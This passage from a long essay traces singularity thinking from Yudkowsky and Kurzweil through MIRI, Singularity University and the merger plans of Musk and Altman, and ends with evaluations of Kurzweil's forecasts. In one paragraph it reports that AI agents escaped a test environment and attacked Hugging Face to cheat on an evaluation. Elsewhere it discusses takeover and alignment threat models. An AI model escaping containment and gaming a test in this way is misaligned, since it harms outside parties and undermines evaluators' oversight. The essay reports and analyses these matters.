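Yudkowsky thought the core claims supported one another, although none implied the others. He objected to combining the strong claims because they tend to contradict one another. Someone who extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099 is predicting what Vinge called unpredictable. They are also assuming that progress will stay on the old curve, when Yudkowsky thought it would be much faster. He complained that people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste".

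The strong claims have different practical implications. If technology follows smooth curves, people can see what is coming and prepare for it, and Kurzweil's brain nanobots can arrive on schedule and let people keep up. In an intelligence explosion, machines might go from human level to far beyond it while the nanobots are still in the laboratory, and the goals of the first machine to do so would matter most.

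The strong event-horizon claim would make both kinds of preparation pointless, and Yudkowsky came close to making it in 1996, when he called discussion of life after the singularity futile. But the chess example he used to explain the claim suggests that some predictions are still possible. A weaker player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win without knowing which moves it will make. Friendly AI depends on predictions of this kind, about the outcome a mind will reach rather than the steps it will take.

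### Singularity University

Kurzweil founded Singularity University with Peter Diamandis, a space entrepreneur and chairman of the X Prize Foundation, which awards prizes for technical feats. According to an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, they held an exploratory meeting in November 2007 and a founding meeting in September 2008, hosted by NASA's Ames Research Center in Silicon Valley. The school opened on the Ames site in 2009. NASA (2009) published a clarification because its announcement had caused confusion by calling NASA staff founders.

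The University ran a summer programme for graduates and entrepreneurs and shorter courses for executives, but it did not award degrees. By 2012 it had taught people from more than 70 countries. Companies provided much of the money. According to another archived copy of Wikipedia's *Singularity University*, early sponsors included Google, Nokia, Autodesk and Genentech, and Google gave $1.5 million a year until it ended the grant.

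Singularity University's subjects in 2012 were AI and robotics, energy, biotechnology, medicine, computing, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. Rob Nail, the chief executive, said that its mission was to make leaders aware of the "disruptive implications and opportunities" of accelerating technologies and to help them become innovators. "Disruptive" could refer to lost jobs and failed companies or to something worse, but no subject was devoted to the risks. Individual teachers may still have discussed them, and Kurzweil had written a long chapter about the dangers in 2005.

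Fox thought the University had little to do with the singularity, even in Kurzweil's sense. Kurzweil wrote about a transformation of human life in the 2040s, while the school mostly taught impressive technology that was nearly ready to use. Fox reported that Yudkowsky called this "technoyay". Muehlhauser thought the University's staff would disagree. They could fairly say that if change is accelerating towards a singularity, teaching people to contribute to it, or at least to cope with it, is work on the singularity.

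### The sale of the Summit and the name

On 6 December 2012 the University announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the web address singularity.org. The Institute would carry on under a new name and help produce the Summit in some later years.

Muehlhauser gave the Institute's reasons in the same announcement. He said that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000 and that a new name would end the confusion between the two organisations. The money would help the Institute expand its technical research, for which it was seeking mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists. In the December newsletter he told supporters that the Institute had spent twelve years mainly building a movement and could now say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI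 team.

The Institute was also handing over its other outreach. The Center for Applied Rationality, a new, separate organisation, took on its training in clear thinking. The month before, Yudkowsky and three other researchers had spent a week on a mathematical problem related to Friendly AI, partly to see whether such problems were tractable. According to the newsletter, the result was equivalent to an estimated one to three papers.

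On 30 January 2013 the Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, to avoid confusion with the University. It chose a very general name because it had found through market research that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

### Why they parted

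In their own statements, the organisations attributed the split to confusion over names, the Institute's turn to research, and its need to fund that research. They did not mention a quarrel over whether superintelligence was dangerous.

It is still reasonable to infer a disagreement of that kind. The Institute now wanted mathematicians to work on how to make AI safe, while the Summit gave much of its time to people who were optimistic or had other interests. Fox thought the conference had been off-topic for the Institute from the start, and useful mainly because famous speakers made the Institute look serious. One donor who commented on his essay was delighted by the sale and found it bizarre that the Institute had been giving stage time to people who did not really agree with it. These are supporters' opinions, not evidence of what the directors said to one another, and Fox was struck by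 how amicable the settlement was.

Recruitment may have mattered more than doctrine. Muehlhauser commented under the same essay that writing about advanced technology had not attracted enough people who could think sensibly about the future. Yudkowsky had therefore built a community around good reasoning, largely through LessWrong, and the Institute returned to AI once that community existed. If the Institute was now recruiting from it, the Summit was less useful to the Institute than to the University, which wanted a large public event.

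The Institute also had critics. In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, a reader told Muehlhauser that essentially no academics believed the Institute was doing high-quality research. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the Institute. Its decision to concentrate on mathematics under a sober name may have been a response to such criticism, but the announcements of the sale do not mention this.

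### What became of the University

Singularity University began turning itself into a private company in 2012. That November, it announced that it had bought Singularity Hub, a technology news site (Singularity University, 2012). In 2019, it announced that it had bought another, Futurism (Singularity University, 2019).

Losing Google's grant seriously hurt the summer programme. In February 2018 a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation described further troubles, including an executive's theft from the organisation and an allegation that a teacher had sexually assaulted a student.

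The parent company is now called Singularity Group. Singularity University's staff profile, *Ray Kurzweil*, still lists Kurzweil as co-founder, chancellor and board member, while Lifeboat Foundation's *Ray Kurzweil* lists him as the group's chairman emeritus. His main work moved to Google in 2012, when Larry Page recruited him to work on language software.

### From building superintelligence to opposing it

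The renamed Institute spent its first years on mathematical problems, such as how an AI could reason reliably about its own reasoning. Its funding grew after public concern about AI rose in 2014 and 2015, and in 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave it $7.7 million over two years. By then it was keeping much of its research private. In 2018 it had adopted a policy of not publishing by default, because it feared that its results would help others build dangerous systems.

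Yudkowsky meanwhile lost hope that the research would be ready in time. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. In January 2024 the Institute announced that it was now prioritizing policy and public communication. It wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people until researchers understood such systems far better and could protect them from misuse.

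Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Institute's president, made the case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argue that nobody could reliably control the goals of a superintelligence built with anything like current methods, because companies train a very large network until it behaves well instead of writing its goals into it line by line. They expect that a superintelligence with goals nobody chose would take the resources people need to live, for the reasons Omohundro gave in a 2007 talk at an Institute event.

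The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, so it cannot justify such a confident title. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also requires that training almost always fails to produce good goals, and that nobody notices the failure until it is too late to correct. Someone who thinks developers will have many chances to find and fix bad goals in weaker systems can accept everything Yudkowsky concluded in 2002 and still reject the book's conclusion.

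## Merger as protection: Musk, Altman and other technology leaders since 2016

Kurzweil thought people would merge with machines because each new device would be useful and people would want it. Since 2016, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several other technology executives have instead recommended merger as protection against future machines that they think could leave people powerless.

As a defence, merger has to meet stricter conditions than it would as a welcome development that could come at any time. It has to be ready before the threat arrives, and it has to join people to the machines closely enough to change what the machines do.

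### Musk and the house cat

Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, made the argument in public at the Code Conference in California in June 2016. He said that even a kind superintelligence would be so far above people that it would treat them like pets, and that he did not love the idea of being a house cat (South China Morning Post, 2016). According to Digital Trends, he proposed adding a digital layer to the brain above the limbic system, which handles emotions and drives, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. He wanted this layer to work with the person as smoothly as the cortex works with the limbic system.

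Musk described a "neural lace", a wireless link between brain and computer that he thought doctors might insert through the jugular vein without opening the skull. He said somebody had to build one, and Trusted Reviews quoted him as adding that if nobody else did, he probably should.

At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that a fast enough link between brains and computers might solve what he called "the control problem and the usefulness problem" (Fortune, 2017). The first is how to keep a superintelligence from acting against people, and the second is what people are for once machines do everything better. He thought the main obstacle was the speed of the connection, especially for output from the brain. In ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he estimates that computers communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10. At those speeds, a person would need more than 3,000 years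 to send what a computer can send in one second.

By then Musk had founded Neuralink to build the link. The blogger Tim Urban explained Musk's reasons in *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, an essay published on Wait But Why in April 2017 and based on long conversations with him. In 2015 Musk had told Urban that people should not build superintelligence at all. Two years later he said his warnings had clearly had no effect, so he would have to help develop it in a good way.

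Musk saw two dangers in advanced AI. A small group might monopolise it, or it might escape everyone's control. He and Altman had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 mainly to address the first. OpenAI was then a non-profit and planned to publish its discoveries, so that many people would have powerful AI and no single owner could dominate the rest. Musk compared this to a world in which everyone comes from Superman's home planet, which is safer than a world with one Superman who might be a tyrant. Urban pointed out that malicious people could use the published work too.

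Musk intended Neuralink to address the loss of control over AI. He argued that if the link between a person and an AI is slow, the AI will carry on by itself because communicating with the person takes too long. In his view, the more separate the two are, the more the AI is "other" and the more likely it is to turn on people. With a fast enough link, he thought, the AI would feel like part of the person using it. Urban explained that just as nobody says "my limbic system is hungry", a person whose AI layer solved a problem would say "I got it". Urban admitted that he kept grasping this idea and then losing it.

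The case for merger as protection relies heavily on a loose comparison with the limbic system. The cortex and the limbic system evolved in the same body and die with it, so natural selection pushed them towards serving the same ends. An AI layer would run largely on a company's computers, get its goals from its training, and outlast the person. A faster link would help the person notice what the AI was doing and object sooner, but it would also let the AI or a hacker influence the person faster. Urban worried that hackers might change someone's vote or identity without the victim knowing.

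Musk made modest claims for the plan. When Urban objected that people would still think far more slowly than computers, Musk agreed that more bandwidth would not solve every problem, but called it "directionally correct" and asked what other direction anyone would choose. He also thought it would be a good outcome if humans ended up like house cats.

Musk was most insistent about timing, and did not want anyone to develop superintelligence too far before people could merge with it. He had ruled out genetic engineering because a child takes twenty years to grow up, and he estimated that people without disabilities would be able to use a brain interface in eight to ten years, or between 2025 and 2027. Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer whom Urban also interviewed, thought it might take fifty years. Neuralink's devices have so far served a medical purpose, letting paralysed people control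 computers by thought, but Musk founded the company to create a world of "billions of individual human-AI symbiotes" who would make decisions about the future together.

### Altman and the single team

Altman reached a similar conclusion. He was running Y Combinator, a firm that funds and trains start-ups, when Tad Friend profiled him for The New Yorker in 2016 (Lashinsky 2016, *Why Y Combinator Sam Altman Is Silicon Valley in a Bottle*). Altman told Friend that the merger of humans and machines had begun and was the best scenario available. He said that without it there would be conflict, in which either "we enslave the AI or it enslaves us". Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* quotes the passage, including Altman's remark that the "full-on-crazy version" would be for people to upload their brains to the cloud, which he would love.

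A year later he wrote the argument out. Altman, in *The Merge*, reasoned as follows:

- People will build machines smarter than themselves, because scientific advances eventually happen unless the laws of physics prevent them.
- If two species want the same thing and only one can have it, they will come into conflict. Here, each would want to be the dominant species.
- People should therefore want "one team" whose members all care about one another's well-being.
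- Merging is probably the best way to get there. The alternative is that people serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.

Altman did not explain why an AI would want to dominate. Bostrom's argument that almost any final goal gives a mind a reason to gather resources provides an explanation, at least for an AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly.

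The larger difficulty is what Altman counted as merging. He wrote that people could plug electrodes into their brains, or could all "become really close friends with a chatbot". But friendship does not turn two species into one. People and dogs get on well, and people are still in charge. If an AI's friendship were enough to keep the peace, that would be because the AI cared about people, and they would need to make it care with or without a merger. If friendship were not enough, the mild forms of merger would not protect anyone, and only something close to uploading would make people and machines the same kind of being.

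His evidence that the merge had already begun also undermines his argument. He wrote that phones control us, social media feeds determine how we feel, and algorithms that no one person understands pursue the goals their makers set. He said he had been extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to resist. By his own account, the early merge had joined people to machines that worked against their interests.

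Altman also thought the whole world needed to coordinate on superhuman AI and that this would take a long time. He didn't say what governments should agree to.

### Merger becomes optional

Eight years later, merger had a much smaller part in Altman's plan. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" but that it felt surprisingly ordinary. He argued that people quickly come to expect each new wonder, so the singularity "happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. Fast brain-computer interfaces might arrive as a major breakthrough, and some people would probably decide to "plug in", while many would go on living much the same way.

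He now suggested that the best way to prevent conflict was first to solve the alignment problem, meaning to guarantee that AI systems act on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. He used social media feeds as his example of a misaligned system, because they exploit short-term cravings. Yudkowsky had settled on much the same order by the early 2000s, with the machines' goals first and merger afterwards.

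The plan depends on solving alignment, which Altman doesn't think anyone has done. In a 2026 interview excerpted in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he said he gets nervous when he hears that people believe they have solved alignment well enough to keep training, and he asked whose values an aligned system should follow. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI risk, thanked Altman for his 2025 essay but complained in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that it tries to convince readers that everything will be fine when by default it clearly won't be.

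On 1 May 2026 Altman posted that OpenAI wants to build tools "to augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them. Neowin's *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI* contrasted the post with a year of heavy layoffs that many executives had openly blamed on AI. The aim resembles Vinge's intelligence amplification, but OpenAI builds general AI systems, and good intentions are not enough to make such a system a person's tool.

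Altman has not given up the stronger version either. He told The New Yorker in 2026, as quoted by Truthdig, that winning, to him, means that people "crazy uplevel" and "the insane sci-fi future comes true for all of ...".

### Merge Labs and Subsense

Altman co-founded Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface company named after the idea of merging humans with machines. The company announced itself on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, which is based on interviews with all the co-founders except Altman, lists OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital and Gabe Newell, co-founder of the games company Valve, among the investors. TechInformed cites press reports that put the funding at about $250 million and the company's valuation at roughly $850 million. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain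 computer interface venture* ranks Merge Labs as the second-best-funded American company in the field, after Neuralink.

Reports differ on how much of the $252 million, the total from all investors, came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) states only that the company was participating in the round. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces* describes OpenAI as leading the round but adds that it did not disclose its contribution. According to The AI Report's *OpenAI Leads $250M Investment in Sam Altman's Brain-Computer Interface Startup Merge Labs*, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI wrote the largest cheque. The amount OpenAI contributed is therefore unknown. Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Merge Labs in a personal capacity.

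Merge Labs wants to avoid pushing electrodes into the brain. Electrodes pick up only the neurons near them, go a few millimetres deep at most, and can scar the tissue, which makes the signal fade. Ultrasound can pass through many centimetres of brain and, according to the co-founder Sumner Norman, pick out details a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of human cortex that size holds dozens of neurons, so ultrasound alone cannot distinguish single neurons. The company plans to add proteins that attach to neurons and change with their activity in a way ultrasound can detect. The first device might sit on the membrane around the brain, and a later one outside the head.

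Much of this is not yet ready for medical use. Merge Labs has not explained how it would get the proteins into the brain. Core Memory presumes that the company would use gene therapy, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose large enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, expected the work to take many years. The company will begin with medical trials and hopes eventually to sell to everyone.

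Blania's reason for starting Merge Labs differs from Musk's reason for starting Neuralink. Blania said he became convinced that a brain interface is as important as artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, because it would make the technology "meaningful to us" and widen people's experience. OpenAI's reason was that brain interfaces would give people a natural way to use AI. Neither mentioned protection from AI. Merge Labs may still provide some, but it could succeed in widening people's experience without making AI any easier to control.

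In September 2026 Kurzweil became product and vision adviser to Subsense, a four-year-old company in Palo Alto that has raised $27 million. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, explains that a patient would inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose, like an allergy spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. At the launch event Subsense showed a non-working mock-up of the cap, and its experiments have not gone beyond mice.

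The method resembles Kurzweil's old plan to send nanobots into the brain without surgery, but the particles are far simpler because the computing would happen outside the head. His reasons have hardly changed. He said at the event that the point of being human is "to go to greater frontiers", and that smartphones slow people's access to AI.

### "We are in the singularity"

In 2026 several of these leaders announced that the singularity had already begun. They meant quite different things.

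Musk said in January that the singularity had begun, and repeated the claim in July in reply to a post about recent AI advances. The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes a more cautious statement, in which he said the world was in the "very early stages" of the singularity. Altman agreed that it had begun in a podcast published in late July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual singularity, in which people remain in charge and daily life seems normal, with Kurzweil's unmistakable break.

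Altman's remark was alarming because it came days after news broke that agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this did not amount to a singularity because the agents were pursuing a task people had set, not goals they had chosen, and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson's reasons count against the claim that machines have become independent, but Altman had not claimed that. They also offer limited comfort, since an AI can do harm while pursuing a goal that people gave it.

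Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave the most definite account. In a lecture in Bangkok on 17 October, during the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, he said there was now convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he meant a feedback loop in which AI speeds up science and the discoveries lead to better AI. Anthropic's economists modelled an extreme scenario in which annual American output rises from about $31 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. Clark also warned of "potentially great peril" and called for international rules, according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026).

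Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, used the word "singularity" most loosely. In a letter to investors on 19 August, Stripe (2026) announced its largest acquisition so far, and the brothers said they had decided the singularity began on 1 January. They called the term "fuzzy", and Axios' *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026) reports that they meant a major turning point in long-term trends. The newsletter ftav mocked the passage for stating vague ideas as if they were axioms.

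Stripe's figures, reported by Kahn (2026) in *Welcome to the singularity*, show that incorporations through its service for new companies more than doubled, new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, and the median new customer earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart at the same stage. An institute run by the stock exchange operator Nasdaq found that the number of one-person firms had grown by 20% since 2025 while the number of larger new firms had stayed about level, and credited AI agents. This is good evidence that AI has made it easier to start a business alone, which doesn't require any machine to be more intelligent than a person.

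Clark's version comes closest to Vinge's, because it concerns change that people cannot keep up with. As an example, Kahn cites the 722 mathematical papers that OpenAI published in October. A model that OpenAI had not yet released wrote the papers, which address more than 370 outstanding problems. Mathematicians expect to need months or perhaps years to work through them. The example covers only one field, and computers can check many of the results in it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously put humanity "in the foothills of the singularity".

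Musk wanted people to have a merged interface before superintelligence got far ahead. If the singularity has begun, even in Clark's sense, it has begun in the order he wanted to avoid. AI is already producing mathematics faster than mathematicians can read it, while Merge Labs expects years of research and Subsense is testing on mice.

### The critics' case

The philosopher Émile Torres has made the harshest criticism, in Truthdig in April 2026 and The Nation in July. Torres calls Altman a "pro-extinctionist", someone who wants posthuman beings to replace humanity. On this reading, Altman offers people two futures, both of which end *Homo sapiens*. Superintelligence may kill them, or they may survive by becoming digital minds, which would be a new species. Torres points out that Altman signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain digitised when he dies.

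Torres writes that, according to Altman, AI and the people who merge with it will enslave those who don't. This goes further than what Altman said. His remark about enslavement was about a future in which nobody merges. He also called uploading the crazy version of merging, listed milder ones, and in 2025 expected that many people would not plug in.

But the milder versions do not fix his original argument. Turning two species into one would require people to become very like the machines, and Torres is right that most people have not agreed to that and might not want it. Whether this would count as extinction depends on whether the uploaded people would still be themselves, which the philosopher Susan Schneider doubts. In a passage Fortune reprinted, she warns that people who enhance themselves radically may end their own lives without knowing it.

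Torres also asks who would be allowed to merge. Digital minds would need computers that somebody owns, and Torres expects billionaires to keep the masses out. Altman, however, undertook in the principles he published for OpenAI in 2026 to resist the concentration of power "in the hands of the few", and wanted democratic processes, not only AI companies, to settle the key decisions. Nobody outside the company can enforce these promises. He told the podcaster David Senra that people should "deeply control the future", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*. He worried that AI might escape human control, and that fear of this could lead people to accept control by a handful of companies.

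OpenAI's closest reply to the charge that it wants to replace people is a plan that Altman wrote in 2026 with the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In the plan, as TechRadar's *'Entirely automating everything is not the future we want'* reports, OpenAI says that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that powerful systems must remain under human control. This is a clear answer about the next few years, but it is harder to reconcile with Altman's earlier claim that a superintelligence would conflict with people unless they merged with it.

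Other critics object less to the goal than to the race to build superintelligence. In 2015 Musk thought nobody should build it, but he then co-founded OpenAI and later its competitor xAI. Altman said in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", yet he still leads OpenAI, which describes itself as a superintelligence research company. Both men reply, much as Vinge and Kurzweil did, that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so it is better for careful people to take part.

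That reply would be stronger if the careful people had slowed the others down or shared the technology as they planned. Musk wanted OpenAI to prevent a monopoly by publishing its work, but OpenAI now keeps the workings of its best models secret. Each new company has also increased the competition, which leaves less time for brain interfaces to catch up. The reply does explain why someone who believes superintelligence is inevitable would badly want merger. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a sympathetic essay, argues that it is hard to imagine people keeping a collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines. People who think governments could still stop or slow the work have less reason to accept merger for the sake of safety.

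## Have the forecasts behind the merger held up?

Merger can protect people only if the technology that joins them to machines arrives before the machines pull far ahead. Kurzweil gave dates for both. His forecasts about machine intelligence have been much more accurate than those about the human body and brain, and that difference matters more to the case for merger than his overall accuracy.

### Kurzweil grades himself

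In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded his 147 forecasts for 2009. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong, and combined the first two groups to claim that 86% were correct. In an earlier round, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he had counted 108 forecasts and marked 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct.

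Kurzweil called a forecast "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. For example, he had predicted that the fastest supercomputer of 2009 would perform 20 million billion calculations per second. IBM was building a machine of that speed, but it would not start work until 2012.

Kurzweil defended this standard with a scene from his own film. He has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the film, a computer fails in 2029 and passes in 2033. In that case Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil thought his own vision would still be right, because their disagreement was about more than a four-year delay.

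Counting a late forecast as essentially correct is a fair way to judge a vision of the future, but a poor way to judge the claim that merger will protect people, which depends on whether AI or brain interfaces arrive first. If AI comes on time and brain interfaces come ten years late, both forecasts may be essentially correct, but the protection would still fail.

Kurzweil also interpreted his own predictions generously. He had predicted that people would commonly have personal computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct because people carried phones and music players in their pockets. He also cited a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. Another prediction was that people would typically have a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on the desk, and added that a chip with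 several cores contains several computers.

### Independent graders

Stuart Armstrong, who had criticised AI forecasts at the 2012 Singularity Summit, organised an independent check of Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 and reported the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). He divided the forecasts into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and Reddit. Eighteen people volunteered, and nine of them each judged statements in a random order on a five-point scale from true to false. A separate group on Youtopia, a volunteering site, graded the same forecasts.

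Armstrong published his instructions to graders in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. He extended the deadline for the forecasts to 2011. Graders were to count a statement as true only if someone who believed it in 1999 could have used it to their advantage. They were not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt or mark a forecast down for being obvious.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, using 105 statements and 34 graders who made 3,078 judgements. In his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told them to ignore the effects of COVID-19, so Kurzweil got no credit for the sudden spread of remote teaching. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the scores.

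| Graders | Year forecast | Statements | True or mostly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did especially badly on virtual reality. He had expected phone calls to project three-dimensional images convincing enough to make people think the caller was in the room. The graders were most impressed by his predictions that a human underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a major issue despite near-unbreakable encryption.

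### Why the scores differ

Late predictions explain only a little of the difference for 2009, because Armstrong also allowed about two extra years. Much of the rest comes from how the predictions were interpreted. Kurzweil took "common" to mean that a product was on sale and some people used it, while a reader in 1999 would probably have expected to see the product everywhere.

The way people divide a text into forecasts also affects the score. If three statements depend on a fourth and the fourth is wrong, a grader can count one mistake or four. The division can also give a forecaster credit for easy predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, but noted that the second was hardly an achievement.

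Some commenters suspected that the graders knew too little about new technology and so marked real products as missing. Nobody tested this. It could explain some of the gap between Kurzweil's own score of 86% and the graders' 42%, but probably not all of it, and Kurzweil had an obvious interest in a high score.

None of the percentages measures skill, because nobody knows how many of these forecasts an ordinary well-informed person would have got right. Armstrong thought Kurzweil had done much better than chance and was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment", which seems about right. A commenter who looked through the 2019 forecasts noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change, but had done much better on software. His forecasts about speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had come true, though mostly in the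 last few years before 2019.

### The complexity brake

The best-known objection to Kurzweil's dates came from Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn’t Near*, accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would take a very long time. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the argument in steps:

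- Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware.
- Engineers could get the software by understanding the brain scientifically, by copying a brain, or by building something equivalent from scratch.
- Understanding the brain will take too long. Each discovery shows scientists that the next level is more complicated, so they need more and more specialised knowledge. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake.
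- Copying a brain also requires scientists to know how its parts behave, so the same brake applies.
- AI research was not improving exponentially, and it faced a complexity brake of its own.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review. He repeated his argument about the small size of the genome and added that software does improve quickly. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by a further factor of about 43,000.

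This example is a good answer to the claim that only hardware improves. But it concerns one precisely defined problem, and engineers could tell at once whether a new algorithm solved it faster. Nobody in 2011 could define the problem of building a mind so clearly. AI Impacts made a similar complaint about Allen and Greaves, who gave no measurements of progress in brain science or AI, so readers could not tell whether slow progress would still be fast enough.

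Allen and Greaves were wrong about AI built from scratch, because researchers developed large language models without first having to understand how the brain works. But they have been right about neuroscience so far. Kurzweil expected effective models of every brain region by the mid-2020s, and scientists do not have them.

So the brake is no longer a strong argument against Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. It is still an argument against merger, because to build a device that adds thoughts to a brain, someone has to know how that brain represents thoughts.

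### Choosing the milestones

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, objected to Kurzweil's exponential curves. He argued in "The Singularity Is Always Near" that such a curve seems about to shoot upwards wherever the observer stands on it, so someone drawing the same chart a century earlier would also have concluded that the Singularity was close.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, answered that he was comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer finds it difficult to see. He did not mean a point where anything becomes infinite. He said he chose 2045 because of the amount of machine intelligence he expected that year, not because the curve seemed to shoot upwards there.

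That protects the date from Kelly's objection, but not the charts of historical milestones, whose fifteen lists share a bias towards recent events. The charts therefore add little support for the forecast, which depends on measurable quantities such as the cost of computing.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic data. He defined a singularity as a point after which growth accelerates sharply because improvements in computing and AI cascade through the economy. He thought the main question was how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour.

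A standard equation shows why. Let output be

Y = (aL^ρ + bK^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where L is labour, K is the effective amount of information capital, such as computers and software, and a and b are positive constants. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other.

If the elasticity is 1.25, ρ is 0.2. As K grows and L stays fixed, the K term becomes nearly the whole sum, and output rises almost in proportion to K. People can then use the extra output to build more computers, so growth speeds up even if the technology improves at a constant rate. If the elasticity is 0.8, ρ is −0.25, and the K term shrinks towards zero as K grows. Output then approaches a ceiling set by the amount of labour, because the economy runs short of the things only people can do.

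In *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson summarises one of Nordhaus's simulations, which uses an elasticity of 1.25 and has capital becoming 10% more effective each year. Capital slowly takes a larger share of income and growth accelerates. Nordhaus derived six predictions from the model, and the data went the opposite way on four of them. For instance, productivity growth should rise as a singularity approaches, but it had been slowing. Capital's share of income should also approach 100%, and it was nowhere near that. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that there would be no singularity before 2100.

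Nordhaus's tests are good evidence that the economy was not close to a singularity when he ran them, but weaker evidence about what happens next. He published the final version in 2021, before chatbots became widely used, and he estimated how well computers had replaced labour in the past. An AI that learns to do a new kind of work changes how well computers can replace labour. Productivity figures also respond late, because firms take years to reorganise around a new technology.

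Naam raises a related objection to the idea that AI will improve itself ever faster in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*. He supposes that making a mind N times more intelligent takes N² times as much work. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could design one a further 19% more intelligent, and all the gains together would only double the first AI's intelligence. Good's argument leaves room for this result. But Naam chose N² as an illustration, and he gives each generation a fixed amount of time to design the next, so the example shows only that an explosion isn't guaranteed.

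### Computing per dollar and the pace of AI

Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 a $4,000 computer (about $6,000 after inflation) would match the human brain, which he estimated at 20,000 trillion calculations per second. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (Future and Cosmos, 2019) compared this with a top-end Apple iMac Pro, which cost more than $10,000 and performed 11 trillion calculations per second. By that measure, his prediction was too high by a factor of more than 1,000.

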